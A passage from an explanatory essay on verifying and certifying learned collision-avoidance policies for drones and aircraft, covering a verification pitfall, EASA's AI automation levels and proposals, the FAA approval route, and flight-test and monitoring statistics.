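| True position of the intruder | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the right | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| To the left | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

"Clear of conflict" does not have the best score in either situation, so a verification tool would prove that the network never selects it there. But if the system cannot distinguish the two situations, it averages their scores, and "clear of conflict" then has the best average. The proof about the network is correct, but the complete system still does what the property was meant to prevent. Verification therefore has to include the tracker and the averaging as well.

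### What European regulators propose

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, is still writing its rules for machine learning. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | processes information without direct contact with a user or a link to decisions | background analysis of traffic records |
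| 1 | assists a person, who decides | advice to a remote pilot |
| 2 | acts automatically under human oversight | automatic manoeuvre that a pilot supervises |
| 3 | acts with little or no human intervention in real time | drone that avoids traffic by itself |

The examples do not come from EASA. Most of the learned drone controllers described earlier would probably be Level 3, because nobody could approve a new speed or heading every second.

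In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at automation Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning is to follow later, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal therefore does not cover a drone that flies its own learned avoidance manoeuvres, because of both its training method and its level of automation.

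EASA began to fill both gaps in June 2026 with Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no person present. The consultation closed on August 12. A concept paper prepares for future rules but is not binding, so the draft does not itself give developers a way to certify a policy.

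EASA expects evidence that a system works reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions its developers designed it for. For the vertiport policy, these might be up to 25 aircraft at 10 to 16 m/s, with position errors up to 20 m. The evidence has to cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and authorities should ask how the operator will detect whether performance declines after approval. EASA also wants the training data to be representative. In reinforcement learning the simulator generates those data, so developers would have to justify how it models traffic, wind and sensor errors.

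The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two ideas in the draft that bear on learned avoidance. The first is an independent system that oversees the AI in place of a person, which a run-time filter might do. The second is "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to collect data. If the policy's outputs are only recorded, these flights can show how often it would have ordered a manoeuvre, but not whether the manoeuvre would have worked, because nobody flies it and the other aircraft do not react to it.

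Developers also need an argument that connects their evidence to the claim that the policy is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building such arguments, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding. An aircraft would need the same kind of argument, but it would also have to account for other traffic and for the fact that an aircraft usually can't stop.

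### The American approach

The FAA has focused on individual applications before general rules. When a company proposes a system, the FAA uses a document called an issue paper to work through the questions that existing rules do not settle. This approach does not exclude reinforcement learning in principle, but a developer may not know at the start how much evidence will be enough.

Collision avoidance also has an established route to approval. Katz and colleagues describe how committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and operators agree on a performance standard. The FAA then issues a technical standard order for the equipment, and manufacturers must show that each installation is safe on the aircraft that carries it. For ACAS X, the standard includes the decision logic as computer code.

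A trained network could fit into this process more easily if its developers freeze it after training. It would then always give the same output for the same input, and a standard could include its parameters just as the ACAS X standard relies on a table. A policy that kept learning in flight would be much harder to approve, because the version in use would soon differ from the one tested. Even for fixed networks, Katz and colleagues expect certification to require new processes that consider the whole system around the network.

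### From demonstrations to service

The approved ACAS Xa uses a table computed by dynamic programming, and the two American companies mentioned earlier also flew systems with ACAS X logic. The learned policies described so far have flown in demonstrations, mostly on small quadcopters and in one case on a Cessna Caravan. Those flights show that the policies can control real aircraft, but not that they have been certified or fly regularly among other traffic. Razzaghi and colleagues list certifying neural networks for collision avoidance as an open problem.

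Flight tests alone could not close this gap. Even if none of the 279 scripted encounters flown with ACAS Xa had ended in an NMAC, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%. If the positions, delays and turns measured in such flights differ from the simulated ones, the developers have to correct the simulator and repeat the statistical tests.

Monitoring has to continue after approval. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a record of each resolution advisory they issue, and regulators and researchers collect these records to find problems. A learned policy for drones would need similar records, preferably of its observations as well as its actions, so that investigators could tell a bad decision from bad data. A million fleet flight hours without an NMAC would show that the rate was below about three per million hours, provided the fleet's traffic and software had stayed the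 same.
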